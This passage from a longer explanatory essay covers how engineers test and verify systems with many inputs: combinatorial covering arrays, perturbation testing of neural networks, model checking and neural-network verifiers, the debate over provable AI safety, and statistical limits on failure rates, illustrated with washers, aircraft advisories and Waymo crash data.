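From seven tests upwards, every two additional tests nearly quadruple the number of inputs that can be covered. The number of tests needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number of cases grows exponentially.

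The same is true for combinations of three or more inputs, and random tests show why. If each input has *v* levels, a random test has one chance in *v*ᵗ of containing a given *t*-way combination. Each further test therefore reduces the expected number of missing combinations by a constant factor. For pairs among twenty two-level sensors, the expected number missing after *M* tests is 760 × (3/4)*ᴹ*, which falls below one at 24 tests. If the average is below one, at least one set of 24 tests must miss nothing. Adding inputs increases the starting figure of 760 only as a power of their number, and a few more reductions by the constant factor make up for that. NIST gives the resulting rule:

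number of tests is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ × log *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs. The number of tests rises steeply with the number of levels per input and with *t*. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 inputs, but it advises testers to keep the number of levels per input below about ten. For twenty inputs at ten levels each, according to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, one tool covers all the pairs in 180 tests, but covering all the four-way combinations may take around 20,000. Covering the six-way combinations would take at least a million, because any six inputs have 10⁶ settings and each test can contain only one of them. The increase is smaller when each input has two levels, and thirteen tests are enough to cover every three-way combination of ten such inputs.

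### A check against every configuration

Counting the faults that a selection of tests misses requires a full list of the faults, which bug reports don't provide. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, obtained such a list for JHipster, a program that generates the code for a web application from options the user selects, such as the type of database and the way people log in. They left out some options, including a commercial database that was hard to automate, and tested all 26,256 remaining configurations. Two people spent four months building the test system, and the tests then ran on 80 machines for four nights.

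They found that 9,376 configurations, or 35.7 per cent, failed to compile or build. Nearly all of these failures came from six faults, much as a few defects had caused many failures in the smart sensor. Five of the six faults involved two options each, and one involved four. The most damaging was a line missing from one template file, which affected all 3,519 configurations that combined the database MariaDB with the build tool Gradle.

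JHipster's developers had been testing twelve configurations they considered representative, and these revealed none of the six faults. The researchers kept quiet about their findings to see how soon users would notice. Users reported the MariaDB and Gradle fault about six weeks after the release, and the developers fixed the four-option fault after about three months.

With the complete results, Halin and colleagues could check how many faults any selection of configurations would have caught. The table's last column gives the average for random selections of the same size.

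| Selection | Configurations | Faults found | Faults found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Every option | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Every pair of options | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Every three-way combination | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Every four-way combination | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

The 41 configurations that contained every pair of options were certain to catch the five two-option faults, but they missed the one that needed four options. The 126 configurations that contained every three-way combination caught that fault as well as the other five, but only by luck, since they did not contain every combination of four options. Both sets did slightly better than random selection, which also did well because most of the faults affected hundreds or thousands of configurations.

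The number of options needed to trigger a fault was a poor predictor of how many configurations it affected. The four-option fault affected 1,468 configurations, while a two-option fault involving the MongoDB database and social network login affected only 128, because few valid configurations include both options. Testing 41 randomly chosen configurations would have found the two-option fault less than one time in five, whereas a covering array of all pairs must include that combination. Covering arrays are most useful for faults like this, which take few options to trigger but appear in few configurations.

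The JHipster results support the interaction rule, with some reservations. They cover one version of one program, which, unlike the software in NIST's data, had no fault that depended on a single option. The failures found were also crude. A configuration counted as sound if it compiled, built and passed the available tests, which on average ran fewer than half the lines of its Java code. Subtler faults that need more options to trigger them could have been missed, even though every configuration was tested.

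### What counts as an input to a neural network?

The branch explanation does not carry over easily to neural networks. A network performs the same arithmetic on every image, and its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, not on conditions a programmer wrote. In slides from 2023, Kuhn asks whether failures of autonomous systems also depend on one to six factors, and leaves the question open.

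The answer depends on what counts as an input. If each pixel is an input, covering arrays are easy to build but almost worthless. By the formula behind the table of tests, 17 pictures are enough to include every combination of settings for every pair of 10,000 black-or-white pixels. If the pixels receive their patterns in random order, one picture is entirely black and the others look like television static. A tester could not use them to learn whether a program confuses huskies with wolves. No particular combination of a few pixels defines a wolf, since moving the animal slightly to the left changes thousands of them.

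Researchers therefore use properties of the scene or picture, such as rain, brightness or blur, as factors. This makes the tests meaningful, but the number of factors in a failure then depends on who describes it. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Kuhn's slides list only two factors, the white truck and the bright sky, for what appears to be the same crash.

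Combinations of such properties seem to matter. Kuhn describes a program that looked for aircraft in satellite images from two parts of California. Its developers described each image by twelve features with three levels each. A version trained on 21,151 images from the south did worse on images from the north, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did equally well on images from both regions. About 12 per cent of the pairs of feature levels in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2 per cent of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. This fits the idea that a network fails on combinations missing from its training data, as the wolf classifier did, though it is only one comparison.

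A 2023 study by Klück and colleagues, which NIST cites, compared several ways of choosing simulated scenes for testing driving software. Tests covering every three-way combination of conditions found all the fault types the researchers had listed, while random tests and automated searches did not do so in every experiment.

### Several disturbances at once

Two studies from 2026 tested neural networks on every combination of a chosen set of disturbances. *TestifAI* (Arif et al., 2026) used five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and objects on the road, and deciding whether two written questions mean the same. The disturbances included blur, brightness and zoom for images, and typing errors and synonyms for text. Each had five degrees of severity plus "none", so three disturbances make 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 use a single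 disturbance, 75 use two and 125 use all three.

For each combination of disturbances, the study measured the share of a whole collection of images or questions that the network classified correctly. If the disturbances acted independently, these shares would multiply. Three disturbances that individually leave 90, 80 and 70 per cent correct would together leave about 50 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Since real disturbances may interact, the researchers trained a second program on the results for single disturbances and pairs to predict the rest. They then compared its predictions with the true results for every combination of three or four disturbances.

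The reported overall error was less than 7 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the individual predictions for three disturbances were within ten percentage points of the true value, although this includes the combinations from which the program had learned. The predictions were less accurate when all three disturbances were severe, with an error of up to 11 points for that group as a whole. With four possible disturbances, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two or fewer, so good predictions for the rest save a great deal of testing.

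This finding resembles the interaction rule, but it concerns averages. In the example with independent disturbances, the network gets many images right under any two disturbances but wrong under all three, yet the product predicts the overall share perfectly. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that each failure has only one or two triggers. A developer can use it to predict how much worse the network will do in bad conditions, but not which images it will get wrong. Arif and colleagues also warn that their method can be inaccurate when three or more disturbances interact in ways that don't appear in pairs.

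Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, looked for the combinations most worth testing. Heavy disturbance makes any network fail, but an image that nobody could recognise is a poor test, so they sought combinations that do the most damage for a given resemblance to the original. They listed a combination if no other did at least as well on both damage and resemblance and better on one. They ran all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances on each of four tasks, one with photographs, one with pairs of questions and two in which a model writes code. They measured resemblance in two ways for each task, which produced eight lists with 170 entries in total. The table adds up the lists.

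| Disturbances | Share of the 1,296 combinations | Entries on the lists | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 30 | 18% |
| Two | 12% | 62 | 36% |
| Three | 39% | 56 | 33% |
| Four | 48% | 22 | 13% |

Single disturbances and pairs make up a far larger share of the lists than of all combinations, so it makes sense to test them first. But a tester who stopped at pairs would miss nearly half the entries. The choice of resemblance measure also affects the lists. For the photographs, the list included four triple disturbances when the measure compared each image with its original, and fourteen when it compared the whole collections.

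An entry with three disturbances does not prove that the network needed all three to fail, because two alone might have caused only slightly less damage. The lists are therefore not a count of triggers like the one in NIST's bug reports. Neither study combined more than four disturbances, so they cannot show whether the maximum of six holds for neural networks. The networks were also small by current standards. The code-writing model, for example, is from 2022 and has two billion adjustable numbers.

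Both studies work only with disturbances that have meaningful levels. Arif and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks in which someone calculates slight changes to many pixels to mislead a particular network. Such an attack is a single factor if the tester lists "attacked image" as one. But if each altered pixel counts as an input, the failure may depend on thousands of inputs, and an array of six-way combinations is unlikely to contain it.

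## Can a system be proved correct without trying each case?

A designer can prove that a system meets a requirement in every case at once if the system follows a known rule that makes the worst case easy to find. Suppose a washer must finish within 90 minutes. It runs for 20 minutes, plus a fixed number of minutes for each of its twenty sensors that is on. Each sensor can only add time, so the longest wash is the one with every sensor on. If each adds three minutes, that wash takes 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 minutes, so all 1,048,576 cases meet the limit. If the sensors add different amounts, finding the longest time still takes only twenty additions. A twenty-first sensor would double the number of cases but require only one more addition.

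This proof verifies the time limit without running a load, so a large number of cases does not by itself rule out verification. But the designer needs the formula, which is why Dijkstra insisted on examining the mechanism's internal structure. The proof also covers only what the formula describes. If a kinked hose slows the filling, a wash may still exceed the limit.

Adding up each sensor's worst case can give too loose a bound when sensors interact. Suppose a wash takes 20 minutes, a heavy load adds 30 and dirty water adds 30, but the machine saves 20 minutes when both occur because it can combine two soaks. Adding the positive terms gives an upper bound of 80 minutes, although the longest wash takes 60. If the limit is 70 minutes, that bound is too loose to prove the requirement. The designer can prove it by considering light and heavy loads separately. Light loads take at most 20 + 30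 = 50 minutes. Heavy loads start at 50, and dirty water adds a net 10, which makes 60. Both maximums are within the limit.

With twenty sensors, any of the 190 pairs might add or save time. The designer may have to split on a second sensor and then a third, and each round of splitting can double the number of parts. In the worst case, splitting continues until each part contains a single case, so the proof has to check every case. No known method avoids exponential growth for every possible set of pairwise effects. The size of system that can be proved correct therefore depends on how soon the bounds become tight enough.

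### Checking many states at once

Model checking applies proof to systems that change over time. A model checker is a program that starts from a model's initial states, follows every step the model allows and looks for a violation of the specification. If it finds one, it reports the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the model meets the specification.

States multiply here as they did for the ten processes with 10¹⁰ joint states. Even a single program with three 32-bit variables has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible states. Tripakis calls this state explosion the number one problem in formal verification, still unsolved but much less severe than it was forty years ago. *Scalable Formal Verification of Modular Concurrent Systems* (Khlifa, Abid and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a major obstacle.

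One remedy is to check only one order of steps when the order makes no difference, as is often the case when two processes each change only their own data. Another remedy, symbolic model checking, describes a set of states with one condition. For example, "the load is heavy" covers 524,288 of the twenty-sensor washer's cases.

Many symbolic tools store such conditions as binary decision diagrams. A diagram tests one input after another and merges branches whenever the remaining tests would lead to the same results. For the condition "an even number of the 20 sensors is on", a full tree of tests has 1,048,576 endpoints, but the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. It needs one test for the first sensor and two for each of the other nineteen, or 39 in all.

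The checker calculates a single diagram representing every state that the system can reach in one step from the states found so far. It adds these states to the set and repeats until no new ones appear. If the final set contains no forbidden state, the system can never enter one. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke, McMillan and colleagues, 1990) applied this method to a simple pipelined circuit.

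The saving depends on how well the branches merge. The computer scientist Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of digits, whatever the order of the questions, so they are a poor tool for checking Dijkstra's multiplier. Engineers can instead follow how such a circuit adds up its partial products, which is the kind of structural reasoning Dijkstra asked for.

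*Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (2025) shows how much the structure matters. In it, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues modelled a satellite's operating modes as a set of state machines, one for each piece of equipment or control function. They enlarged the model step by step from 9 machines to 254 and checked whether it could ever get stuck in a state with no way forward. Each model-checking tool had 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory.

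When the machines exchanged no messages, tools that stored every state separately reached 19 to 24 machines, and a tool that also skipped redundant orderings reached 27. The symbolic tools handled all 254 machines, and one of them took 50 seconds. The model of all 254 has 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states, about a seventeenth of the number of atoms that Haug and colleagues give for the known universe.

Messages between the machines made the task much harder. When machines had to send and receive at the same moment, only one tool still reached 254 machines. When messages could wait in a queue, the best tool stopped at 37 machines if each queue held one message and at 26 if it held three. The number of states explains only part of this. It grew most slowly in the version with simultaneous messages, yet most of the symbolic tools handled that version less well than the one without messages, because communication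 made the diagrams larger.

The largest models consisted mostly of copies of a few simple machines, which favours symbolic methods. The researchers consider 250 machines exceptional for an early spacecraft design, so the lower limits may be enough in practice. They also found real design errors in the smallest version. In one, a machine waited for a message that another part of the design prevented its partner from sending. Simulation would probably have missed such errors because they appeared only when the machines acted in a particular order.

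Some industrial models are too complex even for this approach, so engineers limit the number of steps checked. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) describe such a check for a BMW vehicle control system in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*. They wanted to prove that the system would switch to the right operating mode after any single or double failure of its control units, communications or power supplies. Their model had 69 variables and 38 requirements, and each step represented 10 milliseconds. A check limited to 100 steps would cover one second of operation completely, but would miss failures that take longer to develop. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner also warn that simplifying the system into a model can hide some failures and introduce others.

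### Proof over a region of inputs

A neural network is hard to test case by case, but its formula is fully available. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In a ReLU network, the most common design, it then replaces any negative sum with zero. A verifier can calculate upper and lower limits on each neuron's output over a whole region of inputs, then use those limits to calculate the next layer's.

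A tiny network shows the method. Let *x* be the water temperature a detergent is made for and *y* the actual temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two neurons and extends the wash when the temperatures differ:

*a* = max(0, *x* − *y*), *b* = max(0, *y* − *x*), extra minutes = 20*a* + 20*b*

Suppose the network must never add more than 30 minutes. Each neuron can range from 0 to 1, so the simple bound on the extra time is 40 minutes. This bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, although one of them is always zero. The verifier can split the region at *x* = ½. In the lower half *a* is at most ½, and in the upper half *b* is at most ½, so the bound in each half is 30 minutes. These two calculations prove the requirement for every pair of temperatures in the region, although there are infinitely many.

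The verifier could also split on the neurons. If *x* is at least *y*, then *b* is zero and the extra time is at most 20 minutes. The bound is the same when *x* is less than *y*, and 20 minutes is the true maximum. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, while splitting on neurons suits networks with thousands of inputs. Stronger verifiers also track how each neuron's output depends on the inputs, which tightens the bounds before any splitting.

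*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied proof to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft to turn when another comes too close. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If each input is a 32-bit number, a network has about 10⁴⁸ input combinations, as many as the smart sensor's smoothing function.

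Each of the network's 300 neurons is either active or at zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within any one pattern, the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that splitting the search into both possibilities for every neuron makes it grow exponentially. The Reluplex program delays these splits. It lets a neuron temporarily break the rule that its output is the larger of its input and zero, repairs mismatches as it goes, and splits only when repairs are not enough. Many neurons never need splitting, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

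The first ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Researchers now use them as a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of just under two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. One tool took one to three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Each proof covers every point in its region, whereas the VerticalCAS study ran a single test per cell.

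### Why the worst case remains exponential

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a requirement of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it once, but every known method for finding one, or for showing that none exists, can take exponential time. A method that was always fast for any one NP-complete problem could be used to solve all the others quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

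The proof rests on a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether any combination of settings meets every condition on a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "the load is heavy, or the water is dirty, or the fabric is thin". One neuron can check one condition. Let *h*, *d* and *k* be 1 for heavy, dirty and thick, and 0 otherwise. Then max(0, *k* − *h* − *d*) is 1 only for a light, clean load of thick fabric, the one combination that breaks the condition. A network with a neuron for each condition can count the broken conditions, and further neurons can enforce that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input with a count of zero then solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly.

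This partly supports Haug and colleagues. When inputs interact in arbitrary ways, no known proof method avoids exponential growth in general. But the result concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 inputs, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Four of the thirteen tools gave correct answers for all 100 networks.

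The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. The competition used a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs or the cases to be checked. The two leading tools still solved all 120 tasks in this group, but the tool that came third overall solved only 94.

### What verifiers can prove today

The regular part of the competition had 3,373 tasks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The next table shows its results on selected groups of tasks.

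| Network's task | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, transformer network | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
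| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall share is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who proposed the tasks chose how hard to make them. For some groups they removed images that a simple method could already verify. Nearly a third of the tasks came from the sentence classifiers, and without those tasks the winner's share falls to 91 per cent.

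Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The winning tool solved every task for the largest network, though some of those tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the tasks unsolved for transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models. These transformers were tiny, with two or three layers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but Ladner and colleagues warn that these tasks may not expose faulty verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks.

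For the control systems, a proof covers every state within the stated limits, while for photographs it usually covers only slight changes to one picture. If each of a picture's 3,072 colour values may rise or fall by up to two shades out of 255, there are as many as 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, versions of the picture, and one proof covers them all. But it does not cover a different photograph of the same animal, and a developer has no formula for the set of all pictures of wolves.

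Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that shifts of two shades would not change the answer for 66.0 per cent. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3 per cent. The share of proof attempts that ran out of time after 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent.

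A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but most tools supply no proof that another program could check. The competition aims to require such proofs in the long term. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a requirement proved by only a narrow margin may fail on the actual device.

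A proof about a network is not yet a proof about the machine it controls. ACAS Xu might give acceptable advice at every moment and still steer two aircraft into each other over a series of turns. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for the complete loop, in which the network's output changes the physical state and the new state becomes its next input. Proofs about the loop also require a model of the physical system. One group of tasks in the neural-network competition concerned the stability of a small drone, and two tools solved all 80. Those tasks modeled the drone with a neural network trained to approximate how a real one flies.

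### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to AI systems with much broader abilities. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute promise.

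The competition includes a small example of this arrangement, in which networks set the output of power stations and the tasks include equations for how electricity flows through the grid. The requirements limit quantities such as the load on each line. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these 69 tasks, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for six. But the tasks' proposers note that the changes in demand the tasks allow do not exactly match physical laws.

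Critics mainly object that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, and that strong guarantees about physical events would require far better models and measurements than anyone has. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of what it does inside a human body. The objection also applies to conditions that nobody has listed. If a proof about Uber's software had assumed that pedestrians always use crosswalks, it could have been valid without applying to the crash in Tempe.

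Harm to people is also difficult to specify. A limit on the current in a power line is a number, but whether a piece of advice manipulates someone depends on the person, the context and what happens afterwards. The sentence classifiers in the competition show the problem on a small scale. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers turned each question and a set of paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, drew a box around them and required the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. The box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out other ways of asking the question, so a proof about the box does not guarantee that the classifier will recognise every phrasing.

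Dalrymple and colleagues accept imperfect models. A model can include uncertainty and use deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what it leaves out. A specification can state a few limits for one task, such as running a power grid, without defining all harm. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, with safety margins. Dalrymple's plans also include a monitor that switches control to a simpler backup system when events depart from the model.

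These replies work best for systems with a narrow task, measurable limits and a safe fallback. They don't answer most of the objection for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on how people respond. Suppose, for example, that a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if its model is adequate, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is inadequate. The overall limit is then only about one in a hundred, and making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. The chance that the model is inadequate has to be estimated from evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't provide it.

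Later work has tried to reduce this dependence on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider many possible models and judge an action by a pessimistic one that still fits the observations. They derive limits on the probability of harm, but these assume the true model is among the candidates. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple designed.

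Researchers have made more progress on reducing the work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The success rate ranged from 27 to 82 per cent, depending on the programming language. In the 2026 competition, the second-placed tool was Vibecheck, most of which an AI coding assistant wrote over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Both results support the hope that AI will make verification easier, but in both cases the AI received a finished specification and did not have to decide what would count as safe.

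## What does a sample of tests say about the untested cases?

A random sample of tests can show how often a system is likely to fail in use, even if nearly all cases go untested. It cannot show which untested cases fail, or that none do. For many products, the rate is enough. For example, most people would accept a washing machine that ruined one load in ten thousand, no matter which load it was.

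### Failing cases and ruined loads

A system's chance of failing in use depends on how often its failing cases occur, not only on how many there are. An engineer finds this chance by adding up the frequencies of the failing cases. The operational profile lists how often each case occurs.

Suppose a two-sensor washer fails only on heavy, dirty loads, which are one of its four cases, while a twenty-sensor washer fails in 1,000 of its 1,048,576 cases. If every case is equally common, the twenty-sensor washer fails in about 0.1 per cent of washes and the two-sensor washer in 25 per cent, even though the twenty-sensor washer has a thousand times as many failing cases.

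Households don't wash every kind of load equally often. In one home, heavy, dirty loads might make up one wash in 500. The larger machine's 1,000 failing cases might all be variations on a light load of office shirts and make up one wash in 20. The ranking would then reverse, because the larger machine would fail more often in that home than the smaller one.

| Washer | Failing cases | Failure rate if all cases are equally common | Failure rate in this household |
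|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Twenty sensors | 1,000 of 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 5% |

Haug and colleagues expect undesirable cases to multiply as inputs are added, but this may well happen without any increase in undesirable outcomes. If the designer of the two-sensor washer adds a fabric sensor but leaves the program alone, the failing case splits into two, one with thin fabric and one with thick, and the machine ruins the same loads as before. After eighteen such additions there would be 262,144 failing cases, and this household would still lose one load in 500.

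### Three divided by the number of tests

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen wash fails. Each wash then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent washes all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A high value of *p* would make a long run of passes unlikely. To find the highest value that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, a tester can set its probability at 5 per cent:

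(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

After 300 washes without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a machine with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. After 3,000 washes without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. If one of *N* washes fails, the limit rises from about 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and if three fail, it rises to about 7.8/*N*.

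The formula does not include the number of inputs, so 3,000 faultless washes support the same limit for a washer with two sensors, twenty or two hundred. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. With twenty sensors, the 3,000 washes leave more than 99.7 per cent of the cases untried. The limit applies to those cases too, but only as a group. All the failing cases, tried and untried, should together come up in fewer than one wash in 1,000.

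### What the rule assumes

The tests must reflect real use. Hans-Werner Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. The same program will score 94 per cent on pictures of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on pictures of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a random sample of its cats and dogs would give 90.7 per cent.

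For the same reason, the rule doesn't apply to the eight washes that cover every pair of settings among twenty sensors. The tester chose them to include rare pairs as well as common ones, so they don't represent ordinary laundry. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing of AI systems for this. The criticism is fair if someone uses such tests to estimate a failure rate, but the tests are mainly meant to find faults.

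The system must also stay the same throughout. If a developer changes the program after 2,000 washes, those washes are evidence about the old version. They remain relevant to the new one only if the developer has some other reason to think the change did no harm.

Testers must recognise failures. If an inspector notices only one ruined load in ten, 3,000 apparent passes support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate instead of 0.1 per cent.

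Finally, the tests must be independent. Washing the same load 3,000 times shows little about other loads, and 3,000 washes in one cool week show little about how the machine works in a heatwave.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Halving the upper limit on the failure rate takes twice as many tests, so confirming a very low rate requires a very long trial. Dijkstra's multiplier takes 20 microseconds per multiplication, so a tester could run three billion random multiplications in under 17 hours. If every product were right, the chance of a wrong one would be below about one in a billion, provided that the test numbers resembled those in actual use. At that rate, a circuit that performs 50,000 multiplications a second could still fail every five and a half hours.

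Aviation authorities commonly require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need about 34. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates in any practical amount of time.

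They also considered two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but they found this still took too much testing. (Researchers have since tried to forecast rare behaviour in language models from smaller samples, which also requires assumptions about behaviour nobody has observed.) The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version could compensate for errors in another.

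As with Mobileye's paired driving systems, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. A laboratory could verify the individual rates in a few years with a dozen machines. But teams often make mistakes in the same places. If the two versions failed together once in a million hours, the pair would be a thousand times worse than the target. The laboratory would again need three billion hours of testing to show that the pair meets the target. Butler and Finelli therefore argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these rates.

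Driverless cars present a similar problem with less extreme numbers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the US research institute RAND, starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

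Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take the same fleet far longer, about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer cars about 96. Chance alone would typically shift the second figure by about ten in either direction, so a shorter trial would be unlikely to show a clear difference between the two rates.

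A failure rate that looks low can still leave a large expected loss if each failure is a disaster. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares severe crashes to winning lottery tickets. A million Powerball tickets are very unlikely to include the jackpot, which has odds of 1 in 292,201,338. After a million losing tickets, the 3/*N* rule correctly puts the chance of a jackpot below three in a million per ticket. But if the jackpot is $1 billion, that limit allows an average payout of up to $3,000 per ticket, when the true average is about $3.40.

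Koopman also argues that rare events on the road have a "heavy tail", meaning there are so many kinds that together they are common. Suppose 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation each arise once in a billion miles. On average, one of them then arises every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet will have met about 9,500 of the kinds. If its engineers fix all of those, more than 90,000 remain, and the cars will still meet an unfixed one about every 11,000 miles.

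If there were only ten kinds, each arising once in 100,000 miles, the overall rate would be the same, but a million miles would almost certainly reveal them all. A sample therefore measures the overall rate equally well in both situations, but it helps engineers reduce that rate much more when there are only ten kinds. Koopman adds that a dangerous situation can consist entirely of familiar things. For example, a car may recognize a person, a pole and a stop sign, but it should respond differently when the person is a construction worker holding the pole.

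### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo's newest safety figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, adjusting for the districts where its cars drive most.

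| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on just three Waymo crashes, a count implied by the published percentages, where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo repeated the same 271 million miles many times, it might plausibly average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even the upper figure is 85 per cent below the human one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Kalra and Paddock needed billions of miles because they considered a small improvement in a very rare outcome, whereas a large improvement in a more common outcome can be detected in far fewer miles.

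The company produced these figures itself, though it publishes the underlying data and describes its methods in peer-reviewed papers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that the company's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

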